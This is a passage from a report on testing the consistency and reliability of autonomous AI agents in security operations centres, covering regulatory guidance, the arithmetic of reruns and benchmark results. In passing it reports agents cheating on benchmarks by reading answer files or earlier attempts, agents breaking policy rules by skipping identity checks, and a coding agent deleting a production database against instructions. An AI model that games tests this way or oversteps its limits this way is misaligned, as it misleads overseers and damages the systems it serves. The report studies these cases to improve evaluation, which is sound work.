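Under the amended Act, the high-risk rules apply to the listed uses, including critical infrastructure, from December 2, 2027, and to AI in certain regulated products from August 2, 2028. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), listed systems in use by the December date stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A SOC that relied on this exemption would have to consider whether a new model counts as a significant change. Other SOCs can still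 ask for Article 12 logging in their contracts. The European Commission expects some organizations, for security or governance reasons, to buy systems that meet the high-risk rules even when the law doesn't require it.

### What the security agencies recommend

The agencies' guidance isn't binding, but it applies to SOC agents much more directly. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced the joint guidance on May 1. It advises that, until evaluation methods and standards mature, organizations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and should prioritize resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency.

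A predictability requirement is still useful under that assumption, but the permission check, the hourly cap and the time to reverse become more important than the tolerated variation. The tolerated variation describes how the agent behaved in tests, so it does not cover unexpected actions. The other three clauses limit the damage from such actions.

The joint guidance advises keeping agents to low-risk tasks, which, read strictly, might rule out isolating laptops. The Australian guide for security chiefs is more permissive, allowing autonomous actions that are narrow and reversible. The July notice combines the two positions by advising that agents start with clearly defined, lower-risk uses and gain autonomy only as confidence and assurance mature. A SOC following the notice might at first let the agent tag alerts and test laptop isolation in shadow mode, where the agent makes decisions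 on live alerts but they are not carried out. The agent would get permission to isolate laptops only after meeting the requirement for that action in shadow mode.

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency publishes a standard for government bodies that use agents. The standard calls for defined decision points and approvals, limits on planning, and ways to halt an agent and restore the last safe state. It also allows agents to run autonomously while people watch and intervene when needed, which is less restrictive than requiring a person to approve each action.

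In the United States, NIST has no finished text on the subject. It is preparing overlays, which adapt its general catalog of security controls to particular kinds of system. Its project page *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists planned overlays for single agents and for groups of agents, as of its last update in October 2026. (A September executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage.) The only overlay text available there is an annotated outline for predictive AI, from January. NIST's separate draft Cyber AI Profile has a section on using AI for defense. The National Law Review reports that it emphasizes human oversight of actions involving AI.

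Neither the joint guidance nor the guide for security chiefs gives a figure for how much an agent's decisions may vary. The SOC has to base any figure, including the 98 percent in the worked requirement, on its own estimate of the harm mistakes would cause.

### The case for acting at machine speed

Waiting for approval also carries risk. The Australian guide for security chiefs warns that attackers use AI to find vulnerabilities faster and exploit them sooner, which leaves defenders less time to respond. Aubley (2026), in *Autonomous AI Defense*, argues that it is time to take defensive AI "off the leash" so that it can detect and fix threats at machine speed. The incident behind the July notice supports both this argument and the case for caution, because models found a new vulnerability and combined several steps into an attack on their own.

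A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Let p be the probability that an alert is a real attack, D the extra damage that the attacker does while the SOC waits for approval, and C the cost of acting on a false alarm. If the action stops the attack and the approver would always decide correctly, acting immediately is cheaper on average when pD > (1 − p)C, which means when

p > C / (C + D).

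Suppose wrongly isolating a laptop costs $200 in lost work, and waiting costs $3,800 if the attack is real. The agent should act whenever the probability of an attack exceeds 5 percent. For the domain administrator's account, suppose acting wrongly costs $60,000 and waiting during a real attack costs $240,000. The threshold is then 20 percent, and it falls to 10 percent if faster attackers raise the cost of waiting to $540,000. With these invented figures, immediate action can be justified even when the alert is probably a false alarm. This is a serious argument against requiring approval for every high-impact action, since delay often does the most damage in those cases.

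The agencies have good reasons for caution. The formula treats each mistake as separate, but an agent that misreads a new log format could disable every administrator's account within a minute, which would cost far more than $60,000 per account. The joint guidance warns that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. The SOC can also reduce D by making approval faster. If a duty manager answers in two minutes instead of twenty, there is much less benefit to acting without approval.

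Responding at machine speed doesn't always require an agent to choose the response, since a playbook can disable an account in seconds. The guide for security chiefs suggests using AI to run several playbooks at once during a surge of incidents, while people oversee high-impact decisions. An autonomous agent is most needed when an attack matches no playbook, but the SOC also has the least test evidence for those cases.

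Both sides can accept the laptop column, but they disagree about the administrator's account. An immediate isolation lowers the stakes there, because it limits the damage during the wait without locking out the administrator. A SOC can estimate C and D from drills and past incidents, but p comes from the agent's judgment, so the calculation is only as good as that judgment. If an agent would put the same alert at 10 percent on one run and 60 percent on the next, the SOC has no sound basis for letting it act alone.

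## How is consistency tested across reruns and reworded prompts?

To measure an agent's consistency, a SOC first has to freeze the logs so that they don't change between runs. It can then run the agent many times on recorded alerts and use a program to compare the agent's decisions and tool calls. It can repeat the test with reworded instructions, altered data formats and failing tools.

### Freezing the logs and choosing the alerts

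Tsegai and colleagues replayed recorded logs in their original order into Wazuh, an open-source SIEM, to give their agents a complete, frozen log store to search. The logs kept their original timestamps, and the agents' searches covered periods measured from the time of the alert, so the same search could return the same entries on any day. The researchers stored the correct answers where the agents could not search.

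Each run also has to start from a clean state. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that leftover files and cached data can cause several runs to fail together or inflate their scores. In some of the company's internal tests, Claude gained an advantage by reading the history of earlier attempts. A SOC agent could do the same if its first run left a note on the ticket. *CORTEX* (2025), which tested a group of cooperating triage agents, prevented this by giving each alert a temporary context and disabling memory shared between alerts. If the live agent uses memory, the tester should instead load the same saved copy of that memory before every run, so that the test reflects the agent actually in use.

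A purely random sample of alerts would contain very few serious attacks, so Tsegai and colleagues grouped the attack alerts by phase and the benign ones by detection rule, then sampled from each group. Their sample still had only two alerts from an intruder gaining administrator rights and three from scans for running services, compared with 126 from someone guessing page names on a web server. They wanted to stay close to the recording's proportions, which is sensible for estimating overall accuracy. A SOC that wants to know how its agent handles rare attacks should include every example it has, add more from exercises, and report each group separately. If decisions vary on 20 percent of rare attacks and 2 percent of everything else, and rare attacks are one alert in a thousand, the average for live alerts is still about 2 percent.

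The sample also needs harmless alerts that resemble the attacks, such as a traveling employee's login that looks like an intruder's. Otherwise an agent that escalates everything will score well. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 cases taken from real failures. That is enough to notice large changes early in development, but far too few to show that an error is rare.

### Reruns, rewordings and faults

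Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times unchanged. In separate tests, they reworded each instruction five ways, altered data formats, and injected faults, so that they could tell which change made a difference. They set the temperature to zero where they could, but a SOC should test its agent at the temperature it uses in live operation.

A language model wrote the rewordings, imitating the typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments of real users. In a SOC, a person should check that each rewording keeps the original meaning. "Search the previous 24 hours" and "search yesterday's logs" sound similar but cover different periods, so an agent that handles them differently may be following instructions.

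The researchers altered the formats by changing field names such as "flight_number" to "flightNumber", switching times from the 24-hour to the 12-hour clock, and wrapping the tools' responses in an extra layer of data. This test probably matters more to a SOC than the rewording test, because the team controls the agent's instructions but not its suppliers' log formats.

The fault test gave each tool call a 20 percent chance of a timeout, a server error or a similar fault. In the paper's pseudocode, the software around the tool retries up to three times before returning an error to the agent. The retries succeed with probabilities of 30, 50 and 70 percent, so all three fail 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5 percent of the time. An error would therefore reach the agent on about 2 percent of its calls, and most five-call investigations would contain none. To test how its agent responds to a failed search,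 a SOC needs to make sure the error reaches the agent.

Some faults produce no error message. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) describes a test system for agents that do jobs such as judging suspicious payments. One of its stress tests simulates such faults by putting missing or extreme values into 10 percent of the tools' responses. The equivalent in a SOC would be a login record with no country or a login count of minus one.

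The tester also has to decide how to count runs that never finish. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) counts them as wrong answers. The security software company Elastic leaves them out of its quality scores and reports them separately. Leaving them out can favor an agent that crashes on hard cases, and *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) warns that rankings based on completed runs can depend on which runs complete. A SOC could record "no decision" as a separate outcome and score it by what would happen to the alert in practice, so a crash would count as an escalation if unfinished alerts go to an analyst.

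### Comparing decisions

Suppose an agent handles four alerts five times each. In the table, C means the agent closed the alert and E means the agent escalated it.

| Alert | Right answer | Five runs | Share right (p) | (2p − 1)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A.** Routine login to the mail server | C | C C C C C | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| **B.** Intruder's login at 3 a.m. | E | E E C E E | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| **C.** Traveling employee's login | C | E C E C E | 0.4 | 0.04 |
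| **D.** Intruder gaining administrator rights | E | C C C C C | 0.0 | 1.00 |

The agent is right in 11 of the 20 runs, so its accuracy is 55 percent. The last column shows outcome consistency, as Rabanser and colleagues define it. A result that is right with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is one half. Outcome consistency is 1 minus the variance divided by 0.25, or 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². The average outcome consistency over the four alerts is 0.60. Alert D gets a perfect score of 1 because the agent is consistently wrong, missing the intruder in every run.

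The number of runs affects this score. An agent that decided by coin toss should score 0, but five runs can't split evenly, so it would average 0.2. With ten runs, it would average 0.1. A team that compares an old five-run test with a new ten-run test could therefore mistake the difference for a loss of consistency.

Khatchadourian's decision determinism compares each run with a reference run, much as an auditor would compare a replay with the original decision. With the first run as the reference, the shares of matching runs for the four alerts are 100, 80, 60 and 100 percent, an average of 85 percent. The formula counts the reference run as matching itself, and excluding that match lowers the average to 81 percent. The score also depends on which run is the reference. On alert B, for example, no other run would match run 3. Khatchadourian also uses a stricter measure, the share of alerts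 on which every run agrees, which is 50 percent here.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k, the probability that all of k attempts at a task succeed. They contrasted it with pass@k, the probability that at least one succeeds. If c of n runs on an alert were right, the estimates are

- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. For alert B, there are ten ways to choose two of the five runs, and six of them contain only right answers, so pass^2 is 0.6. Simply squaring 0.8 would give 0.64, which is slightly too high on average. The tester then averages over the alerts:

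| | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **pass@k** | 0.55 | 0.675 | 0.75 |
| **pass^k** | 0.55 | 0.425 | 0.25 |

Pass@k, which counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds, may matter to a programmer who can test ten attempts and keep the one that works. It is of little use in triage, because nobody knows which of several conflicting decisions is right.

If an agent has the same 95 percent chance of success on every alert, the probability that it gets an alert right in ten out of ten runs (pass^10) is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. If it is instead always right on 95 percent of alerts and always wrong on the others, its pass^10 is 95 percent. A single run on each alert can't distinguish these two agents, which is the main reason to do reruns. The same calculation applies to audits. If an agent has a 95 percent chance of repeating any past decision and an examiner replays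 ten of them, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one will come out differently.

### Did the new wording make the difference?

An agent's decisions vary between reruns of the same prompt, so some will also differ after a rewording that had no effect. Suppose the agent escalates an alert with probability p under the original wording and q under the new one. Two runs with the original wording disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two with the new wording disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). A run with the original wording and a run with the new one disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), which exceeds the average of the other two probabilities by (p − q)². With p = 0.8 and q = 0.5, two runs with the same wording disagree 41 percent of the time on average, and two with different wordings disagree 50 percent of the time, so the rewording accounts for nine percentage points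 of the disagreement.

Rabanser and colleagues measure prompt robustness more simply, as accuracy with the rewordings divided by accuracy with the original, capped at 1. This ratio can miss large changes. An agent that gets 180 of 200 alerts right under each of two wordings scores 1, even if it gets a different 20 wrong each time and so changes its decision on 40 alerts. A SOC should also count the changed decisions.

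### Comparing searches and arguments

Suppose that three of the runs on alert B went as follows:

- Run 1: look up the laptop, search for the foreign address, list related alerts, then escalate.
- Run 2: look up the laptop, list related alerts, search for the foreign address, then escalate.
- Run 3: look up the laptop, list related alerts, then close.

Yagubyan measures the similarity of tool sequences by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another. Similarity is 1 minus the ratio of this distance to the length of the longer sequence. Turning run 1 into run 2 takes two edits and the sequences have three calls, so their similarity is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. Run 3 is one edit away from each of the others, so its similarity to each is 0.67. The average similarity of the three pairs is 0.56.

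In this case the measure penalizes the wrong thing. Runs 1 and 2 get the lowest score, although they made the same searches in a different order and reached the same decision. Run 3 never searched for the foreign address and let the intruder through. A second measure from Rabanser and colleagues compares how often each tool appears and ignores the order. It gives runs 1 and 2 a perfect score, but treats a missing address search like any other missing call.

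Anthropic advises against requiring an exact sequence of tool calls, because agents often find valid approaches that the test's designers didn't expect. It usually prefers to grade what the agent produced. Triage tests need an exception to this advice for essential checks, such as the address search. Comparing the sequences of tool calls is still useful for finding runs worth reading.

Argument consistency compares the values an agent passes to its tools. Yagubyan treats each call as a set of named values and divides the number of values two calls share by the number of distinct values across both. Suppose one run isolates LAPTOP-0417 for 60 minutes and notifies the user, while another does the same for 90 minutes. They share two of four distinct values, so the score is 0.5. The score would also be 0.5 if the second run had isolated LAPTOP-0471 for 60 minutes and notified the user, although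 it would have disconnected the wrong computer. This score therefore can't replace checking that the targets match exactly.

Yagubyan also pairs calls by position, comparing the second call in run 1 with the second call in run 2 even though they use different tools. Matching calls by tool first avoids counting a change of order as a change of arguments.

A program can make all of these comparisons without a language model. Khatchadourian recommends this for determinism checks because a model acting as judge would add its own variation.

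### Checking the agent's confidence

Measuring calibration requires a confidence score from every run. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing a task. The tester groups runs with similar scores, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of runs in its group. The calibration score is 1 minus this average.

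Suppose the agent reports 90 percent confidence on every run of alerts A and D, and 60 percent on every run of B and C. It is right on half the runs of A and D, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 40 points. It is right on 60 percent of the runs of B and C, so there is no gap. The average gap is 20 points, which gives a calibration score of 0.8. That score looks respectable even though the agent is 90 percent confident each time it misses an intruder gaining administrator rights.

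Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen right decision has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Here it is 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. An analyst who reviewed only this agent's low-confidence decisions would never see alert D.

### How many runs show that an error is rare?

Suppose the agent never isolates a server in 300 independent runs. If its true rate were 1 percent, the probability of seeing no cases would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The tester can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 1 percent, but can't rule out a lower rate such as one in 200. For n runs without an error, the limit is about 3/n.

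| Runs with no error | Highest error rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A 1 percent limit may not be reassuring, because in a SOC with 1,000 alerts a day it would allow ten wrongly isolated servers a day. Actions like isolating a server therefore also need a permission check.

The same arithmetic applies to a requirement that the agent make the same decision in at least 98 percent of runs. Establishing this at 95 percent confidence takes 149 runs without a deviation, so ten identical runs aren't enough. The 149-run test would also reject many agents that meet the requirement, since an agent that deviates in only 1 percent of runs would fail it 78 percent of the time. A longer test can allow a few deviations at the same confidence. The requirement should also say whether the 98 percent applies to each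 alert or to the average across alerts, since an average of 98 percent could include one alert in 25 that the agent decides by a coin toss.

These figures assume independent runs, and rerunning one alert gives little information about others. Suppose one alert in 100 contains an unusual log format that always makes the agent isolate a server. A test with 300 different alerts has a 5 percent chance of missing the problem. If the tester uses 30 alerts and runs each ten times, the chance of missing it is 74 percent. With 300 runs of a single alert, the chance is 99 percent.

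Mustahsan and colleagues give a formula for this trade-off. With n tasks and T runs of each, the variance of the estimated accuracy is

σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT)

where σ_b² is the variance between tasks and σ_w² is the variance between runs of the same task. If the budget fixes the total number of runs, nT, then only the first term can change, and it shrinks as n grows. For 400 runs, they calculate that 100 tasks with four runs each give a 68 percent smaller standard error than ten tasks with 40 runs each, if the variance between tasks is about five times the variance between runs.

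Reruns are still necessary for measuring consistency itself. Mustahsan and colleagues use the intraclass correlation coefficient, the share of total variance that comes from differences between tasks, σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_w²). They found that the estimate settled after 8 to 16 runs per task on structured tasks and needed at least 32 on complex ones. The coefficient is 0.61 for the four alerts above. It is a poor target on its own, because an agent that was right 98 percent of the time on every alert would score close to zero. Its accuracy would not differ between alerts, so all the variance would come from reruns.

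Different alerts may not be independent either. Hundreds of mail-server logins that match one rule may be closer to one test case than to hundreds. Tests on rare attacks are usually limited by a shortage of cases. If a test set has two alerts about an intruder gaining administrator rights and an agent catches both, its true detection rate for such alerts could still be as low as 22 percent, and running each alert ten more times would not change that.

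### What a full test costs

A test with 200 alerts, ten runs and five wordings (the original and four others) requires 10,000 investigations. Assuming each one takes two minutes and costs 20 cents, and the SOC can run 20 at once, the test takes about 17 hours and costs $2,000. Repeating every combination with altered formats, with injected faults, and with both would bring the total to 40,000 investigations. Testing the formats and the faults separately, with the original wording only, would bring it to 14,000.

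A SOC can reduce the number of investigations further by testing in stages. It could first run each alert three times with each wording, for 3,000 investigations, and then rerun only the alerts on which decisions differed or a mistake would do serious harm. The first stage will miss some inconsistencies. If the agent deviates in one run out of ten on an alert, there is about a 21 percent chance that all 15 first-stage runs will agree. The tester should calculate the overall consistency score from the first stage alone, because inconsistent alerts are overrepresented in the second.

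Before paying for reruns, the team should decide how small a difference it needs to detect. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) recommends a power analysis, which calculates how many runs are needed to detect a difference that small. In the paper's tests on software repair, an agent's single-run score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run, so an apparent improvement of two points could easily be chance.

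### Elastic's test of models

Elastic, which sells a SIEM with a built-in AI agent, has published how it compares language models for that agent. It plants a simulated intrusion in a live copy of its product, gives every model the same agent, tools and data, and sends each one the same 21 prompts. The prompts cover seven kinds of work, including triage, threat hunting and multi-step response. A full comparison includes more than two dozen models and over 500 conversations.

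Several of its precautions are worth copying. The supposed malware has the fingerprint of a harmless test file that antivirus programs flag on purpose, so the correct answer stays the same from run to run. The system records every tool call with its arguments and results, and removes the models' names before anyone judges their answers. An answer that lacks the necessary tool calls scores at most 6 out of 10, however plausible it is. Elastic also found that mixing the data for two of its tests ruins the results without causing an error, so its software now shows the alert counts and waits for a person to confirm them.

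Elastic's method doesn't measure consistency, because each model answers each prompt once. The three prompts for each kind of work differ in difficulty and aren't rewordings of one request. They also all concern the same real intrusion, so the test would hardly reveal a tendency to escalate harmless alerts. Between runs, Elastic deletes test workflows and archives chat channels but keeps the security cases that the agents open, so a later run might find an earlier verdict in them.

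A SOC that has already chosen its model could fill the largest gap by running each of the 21 prompts ten times. That would take 210 conversations, fewer than half as many as in Elastic's full comparison. The SOC would then need to add some benign cases.

### AiSOC's public test suite

AiSOC, an open-source SOC project, publishes a test suite of 200 synthetic incidents that anyone can run on a laptop in about 35 milliseconds. The suite tests the fixed code around the agent, and AiSOC states that "No LLM agent runs in this harness." It reports 97 percent accuracy at identifying attackers' tactics and a perfect score for response plans, which a buyer could easily mistake for an agent's results.

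AiSOC describes three of its four scoring tests as "tautological by design". In one, a program writes a response plan that includes certain keywords, and another program checks that the keywords are there. Such a test can show that a programmer has broken a template, but not how well a language model plans a response. The fourth test measures how far the grouping rules reduce a stream of 1,000 noisy alerts. AiSOC presents the result of 75 percent as a real measurement, although the test uses a simplified copy of the production code.

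The 200 incidents come from only 55 templates, with names and addresses swapped, so they amount to far fewer than 200 independent cases. AiSOC partly addresses this by also reporting an average over templates. A broken template would affect about four of the 200 incidents, or 2 percent. The ordinary average is therefore less likely to hide a broken template than AiSOC suggests when it says the average would fall by only about 0.5 percent.

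AiSOC also projects a cost of about 1.5 cents per investigation, which would bring the 10,000-investigation test down to roughly $150. It bases this estimate on text length and a price list, assuming about 2,200 tokens per investigation. An agent that reads the results of several log searches could use many times more tokens. The project has planned weekly runs with a live agent to measure actual speed and cost, but the results tables are still empty.

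## How consistent have agents been in tests?

AI agents often succeed at a task on one attempt and fail at the same task on the next. Rabanser and colleagues measured this for 15 models and Yagubyan for six. Neither tested security work, so a SOC can use their results to see where agents tend to vary, but not to predict how much an agent will vary on the SOC's own alerts. Newer models have superseded all of those tested. The most recent, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, came out in May 2026.

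### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues tested models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released since March 2024 on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code, and each has one short correct answer. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer-service desk, where the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes or refunds bookings under a written policy. A run passes only if the booking database ends up in the right state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys, so the team used only the remaining 26.

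GAIA is closer to investigating an alert, because the agent decides what to search for, while τ-bench is closer to a response action, because the agent must follow rules as it changes a system. Some of the variation may come from outside the agent, since web pages can change between GAIA runs and the simulated customer in τ-bench can phrase a reply differently. On the other hand, the researchers acknowledge that testing at temperature zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be at higher temperatures.

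The team has corrected its results since the first version of the paper. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the original formula for outcome consistency gave a task zero unless all the runs agreed. An agent that passed four out of five runs used to score 0 on that task and now scores 0.36. The team also found that agents could cheat on GAIA, for example by opening a file that contained the answer or visiting a website hosting a copy of the benchmark. They blocked these routes and reran the tests, so figures from the early version aren't comparable with the ones below.

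### What improved in two years

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small improvements in reliability. They found moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. The oldest and newest models in the study show which parts improved. These are their τ-bench results, from Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google:

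| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | 20.5% | 80.8% |
| **Consistency** | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| **Robustness** | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| **Predictability** | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| **Overall reliability** | 0.70 | 0.86 |

Accuracy quadrupled while consistency barely changed. Almost all of the gain in overall reliability came from predictability, which the researchers calculate with the Brier score. They square the difference between the agent's stated confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), average this over all runs, and subtract the average from 1. An agent that always reports 100 percent confidence gets a score equal to its accuracy. An overconfident agent can therefore raise its score by getting more answers right, without getting better at recognizing its mistakes.

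The overall score is therefore a poor guide for a SOC. On these figures, the newer agent would repeat its decisions only slightly more often than the older one, though a buyer who saw the score rise from 0.70 to 0.86 might expect a much larger improvement.

### Why a weak model can look consistent

Small models in the study were often at least as consistent as large ones. In both generations of Google models, the smaller Flash model had higher outcome consistency than the larger Pro model on τ-bench, and was level or slightly ahead on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a task in more ways.

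But an agent can also get a high consistency score by failing nearly every task. Under the formula for outcome consistency, an agent with accuracy *a* can't score below (2*a* − 1)². Claude 3 Haiku was right only 12.9 percent of the time on GAIA, so it had to score at least 0.55. An agent that is right half the time can score anything from 0 to 1.

To allow for this, the last column below divides each model's inconsistency (1 minus its consistency score) by the maximum possible at its accuracy. The accuracy and consistency figures come from Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA.

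| Model | Released | Accuracy on GAIA | Outcome consistency | Inconsistency as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude 3 Haiku** | March 2024 | 12.9% | 0.84 | 36% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | March 2025 | 52.5% | 0.73 | 27% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | April 2025 | 46.7% | 0.73 | 27% |
| **GPT-5.2** | December 2025 | 33.2% | 0.58 | 47% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | February 2026 | 76.2% | 0.83 | 23% |
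| **GPT-5.5** | April 2026 | 62.8% | 0.60 | 43% |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash** | May 2026 | 79.2% | 0.84 | 24% |

Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 3.5 Flash have the same outcome consistency, but Haiku mostly repeats failures. After the adjustment, Haiku is clearly less consistent than any of the Google models. The adjusted figures differ more between companies than between model generations. GPT-5.5 was right almost twice as often as GPT-5.2, but its outcomes were nearly as inconsistent.

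With five runs per task, GPT-5.5's score of 0.60 means there is about a 25 percent chance that one of two runs of the same task will succeed and the other will fail. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the chance is about 10 percent. GAIA tasks have many possible wrong answers, and the score counts two different wrong answers as consistent. Triage has only two possible decisions, so two wrong answers to the same task are always the same.

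τ-bench gives a more concrete picture because it has so few tasks. The paper describes five runs per task, but the published τ-bench scores fit three. GPT-5.5's accuracy in Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* is 79.5 percent, which is 62 out of 78 runs (26 tasks with three runs each) and can't be a whole number of runs out of 130. On that basis, GPT-5.5 had mixed results on five of the 26 tasks. The model in Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* had mixed results on six, Gemini 3.5 Flash on four and Gemini 2.5 Pro on ten. A difference of one or two tasks could easily be chance, but even the best of these models changed its result on about one task in seven.

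### Order, difficulty and cost

Agents were more consistent in the kinds of action they took than in the order they took them. On GAIA, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.81 for consistency in kinds of action and 0.61 for consistency in order. A SOC can usually tolerate this, but it makes audits slower because an examiner comparing two trajectories can't expect the steps to match.

Rabanser and colleagues found that consistency usually rose or fell steadily with task difficulty, depending on the model. They had expected that results might vary most on tasks of medium difficulty, since agents should nearly always pass easy tasks and fail hard ones. Some models were most consistent on the hardest tasks, probably because they failed them every time. A SOC that finds its agent very consistent on sophisticated attacks should check that the agent isn't consistently missing them.

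How much work an agent did was also less predictable on harder tasks. Gemini and many of the Claude models took far more actions on these tasks, which the researchers call a "try harder" strategy. If a SOC limits tool calls per alert to control costs, it may cut off the investigations that most need extra searches. The SOC should require an agent to escalate when it reaches this limit, because the agent would otherwise have to decide on incomplete evidence.

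### Rewordings and tool failures

Rewording an instruction lowered accuracy for most models on GAIA. Gemini 3.1 Pro's prompt robustness was 0.86, meaning its accuracy fell from 76 percent to about 66 percent when the questions were reworded. Newer models generally did better. Prompt robustness rose from 0.69 in Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.88 in Gemini 3.5 Flash, and from 0.73 in GPT-5.2 to 0.91 in GPT-5.5.

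The effect was smaller on τ-bench, where GPT-5.5 lost no accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because a customer-service agent has few valid actions to choose from, so a slight misreading does limited damage. On GAIA, an agent that reads a question slightly differently may begin a different web search and get further from the answer with each step. Triage resembles both, because the agent has only two possible decisions but many ways to investigate.

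A perfect score for prompt robustness can also be misleading. Claude 3 Haiku got one on τ-bench, but it passed only about a fifth of the original tasks, so its accuracy could not have dropped much.

Most models scored close to 1 when tools failed or data formats changed. The researchers find it counterintuitive that agents handle technical failures but have trouble with wording. The agents may have coped partly because automatic retries kept most of the errors from reaching them. GPT-5.2 was an exception, losing 38 percent of its accuracy on GAIA in the fault test. The high scores aren't evidence that an agent will respond well when a SOC's SIEM is down for an hour.

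### Do confidence scores identify the mistakes?

Newer models have become better at estimating how often they are right, but not always at recognizing which answers are wrong. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, calibration on GAIA improved from 0.63 to 0.79, while discrimination fell from 0.77 to 0.57. On τ-bench, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.52 for discrimination, where random guessing would score 0.5.

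This matters to a SOC that lets an agent close alerts but sends the least confident tenth of the closures to an analyst. With discrimination near 0.5, the analyst would find roughly a tenth of the wrong closures, about as many as in a random sample. GPT-5.5 did better on τ-bench, scoring 0.72 to GPT-5.2's 0.57. Models differ enough that a SOC should measure discrimination for the model it uses before basing its review process on confidence.

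Errors in the answer key can also distort these scores. When the researchers dropped the 24 faulty airline tasks, predictability improved for almost every agent, because a wrong key makes a confident, correct agent look overconfident. SOC test sets often rely on analysts' past decisions, so when a confident agent disagrees with the key, the disagreement is worth investigating before anyone counts it as the agent's mistake.

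### How often agents broke the rules

The newest models broke the airline's rules much less often than the older ones. The rules prohibited unauthorized changes, wrong payment amounts, skipped identity checks and exceptions to policy. GPT-5.5 broke at least one in about 6 percent of its τ-bench runs, compared with 64 percent for Claude 3 Haiku. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation. A language model, GPT-4o, judged the violations, so these figures are less certain than the accuracy figures.

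Some violations don't change the outcome. In an example from Rabanser and colleagues, an agent correctly changes a booking but skips the identity check because the caller gave a booking reference. The caller is the right person, but an attacker who guessed a reference could use the same shortcut. A SOC agent might similarly isolate the right laptop without first checking the list of protected machines, and a test that examined only the outcome would pass it.

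A 6 percent violation rate is much too high for actions such as isolating servers, even though it has improved. Rabanser and colleagues also cite a Replit coding agent that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. They argue that tests of harm and prompt robustness could have exposed the weakness before release. They are judging in hindsight, since they didn't run the tests on Replit's agent. A permission check would have blocked the deletion without anyone having to foresee it.

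### Ten runs of the same office task

Yagubyan looked more closely at what agents do differently between runs. He gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding a free hour in a calendar and booking a meeting, and ran each task ten times per model, for a total of 1,140 runs. The models are older than most of those in the Princeton study, and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4, dates from May 2025.

| Model | Tool-sequence similarity | Argument consistency | Different tool sequences in ten runs (average) |
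|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.1-mini** | 0.92 | 0.81 | 1.6 |
| **GPT-4.1** | 0.91 | 0.69 | 1.6 |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 0.90 | 0.66 | 1.8 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 0.88 | 0.76 | 2.2 |
| **GPT-4o** | 0.87 | 0.57 | 1.6 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 0.71 | 0.65 | 3.3 |

On average, tool-sequence similarity was 0.87 and argument consistency was 0.69. The agents usually called the same tools in the same order but gave them different search terms, dates or message texts. GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, scored highest on both measures, although the differences among the five proprietary models are within the margin of error. Llama 3.3 70B, the only open-weight model, was clearly less consistent than the rest in its choice of tools. The final written answers were identical less than 5 percent of the time, which is another reason to compare tool calls instead of text.

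Yagubyan then checked whether consistent agents were also more successful by scoring every run. In model-task combinations with a tool-sequence similarity of at least 0.90, agents succeeded 90 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent in combinations with lower similarity. Argument consistency was not significantly related to success. He concludes that variation in arguments is "benign" and that tool-sequence similarity can serve as a measure of reliability when the right answers are unknown.

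The first result is weaker than it looks because a run counted as correct only if the agent called all the tools the task required. Leaving out a required tool in some runs lowers both the success rate and the similarity score, so this definition of success creates part of the relationship between them. The comparison is also between groups of runs, so it doesn't establish that one unusual run is more likely to be wrong than the others. It does suggest that a SOC should distrust its agent on types of alert where the tool sequence keeps changing.

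A triage agent that made the same three searches on every alert and never checked the foreign address would have a perfect similarity score but still miss the same intruder every time.

### When the argument is a server

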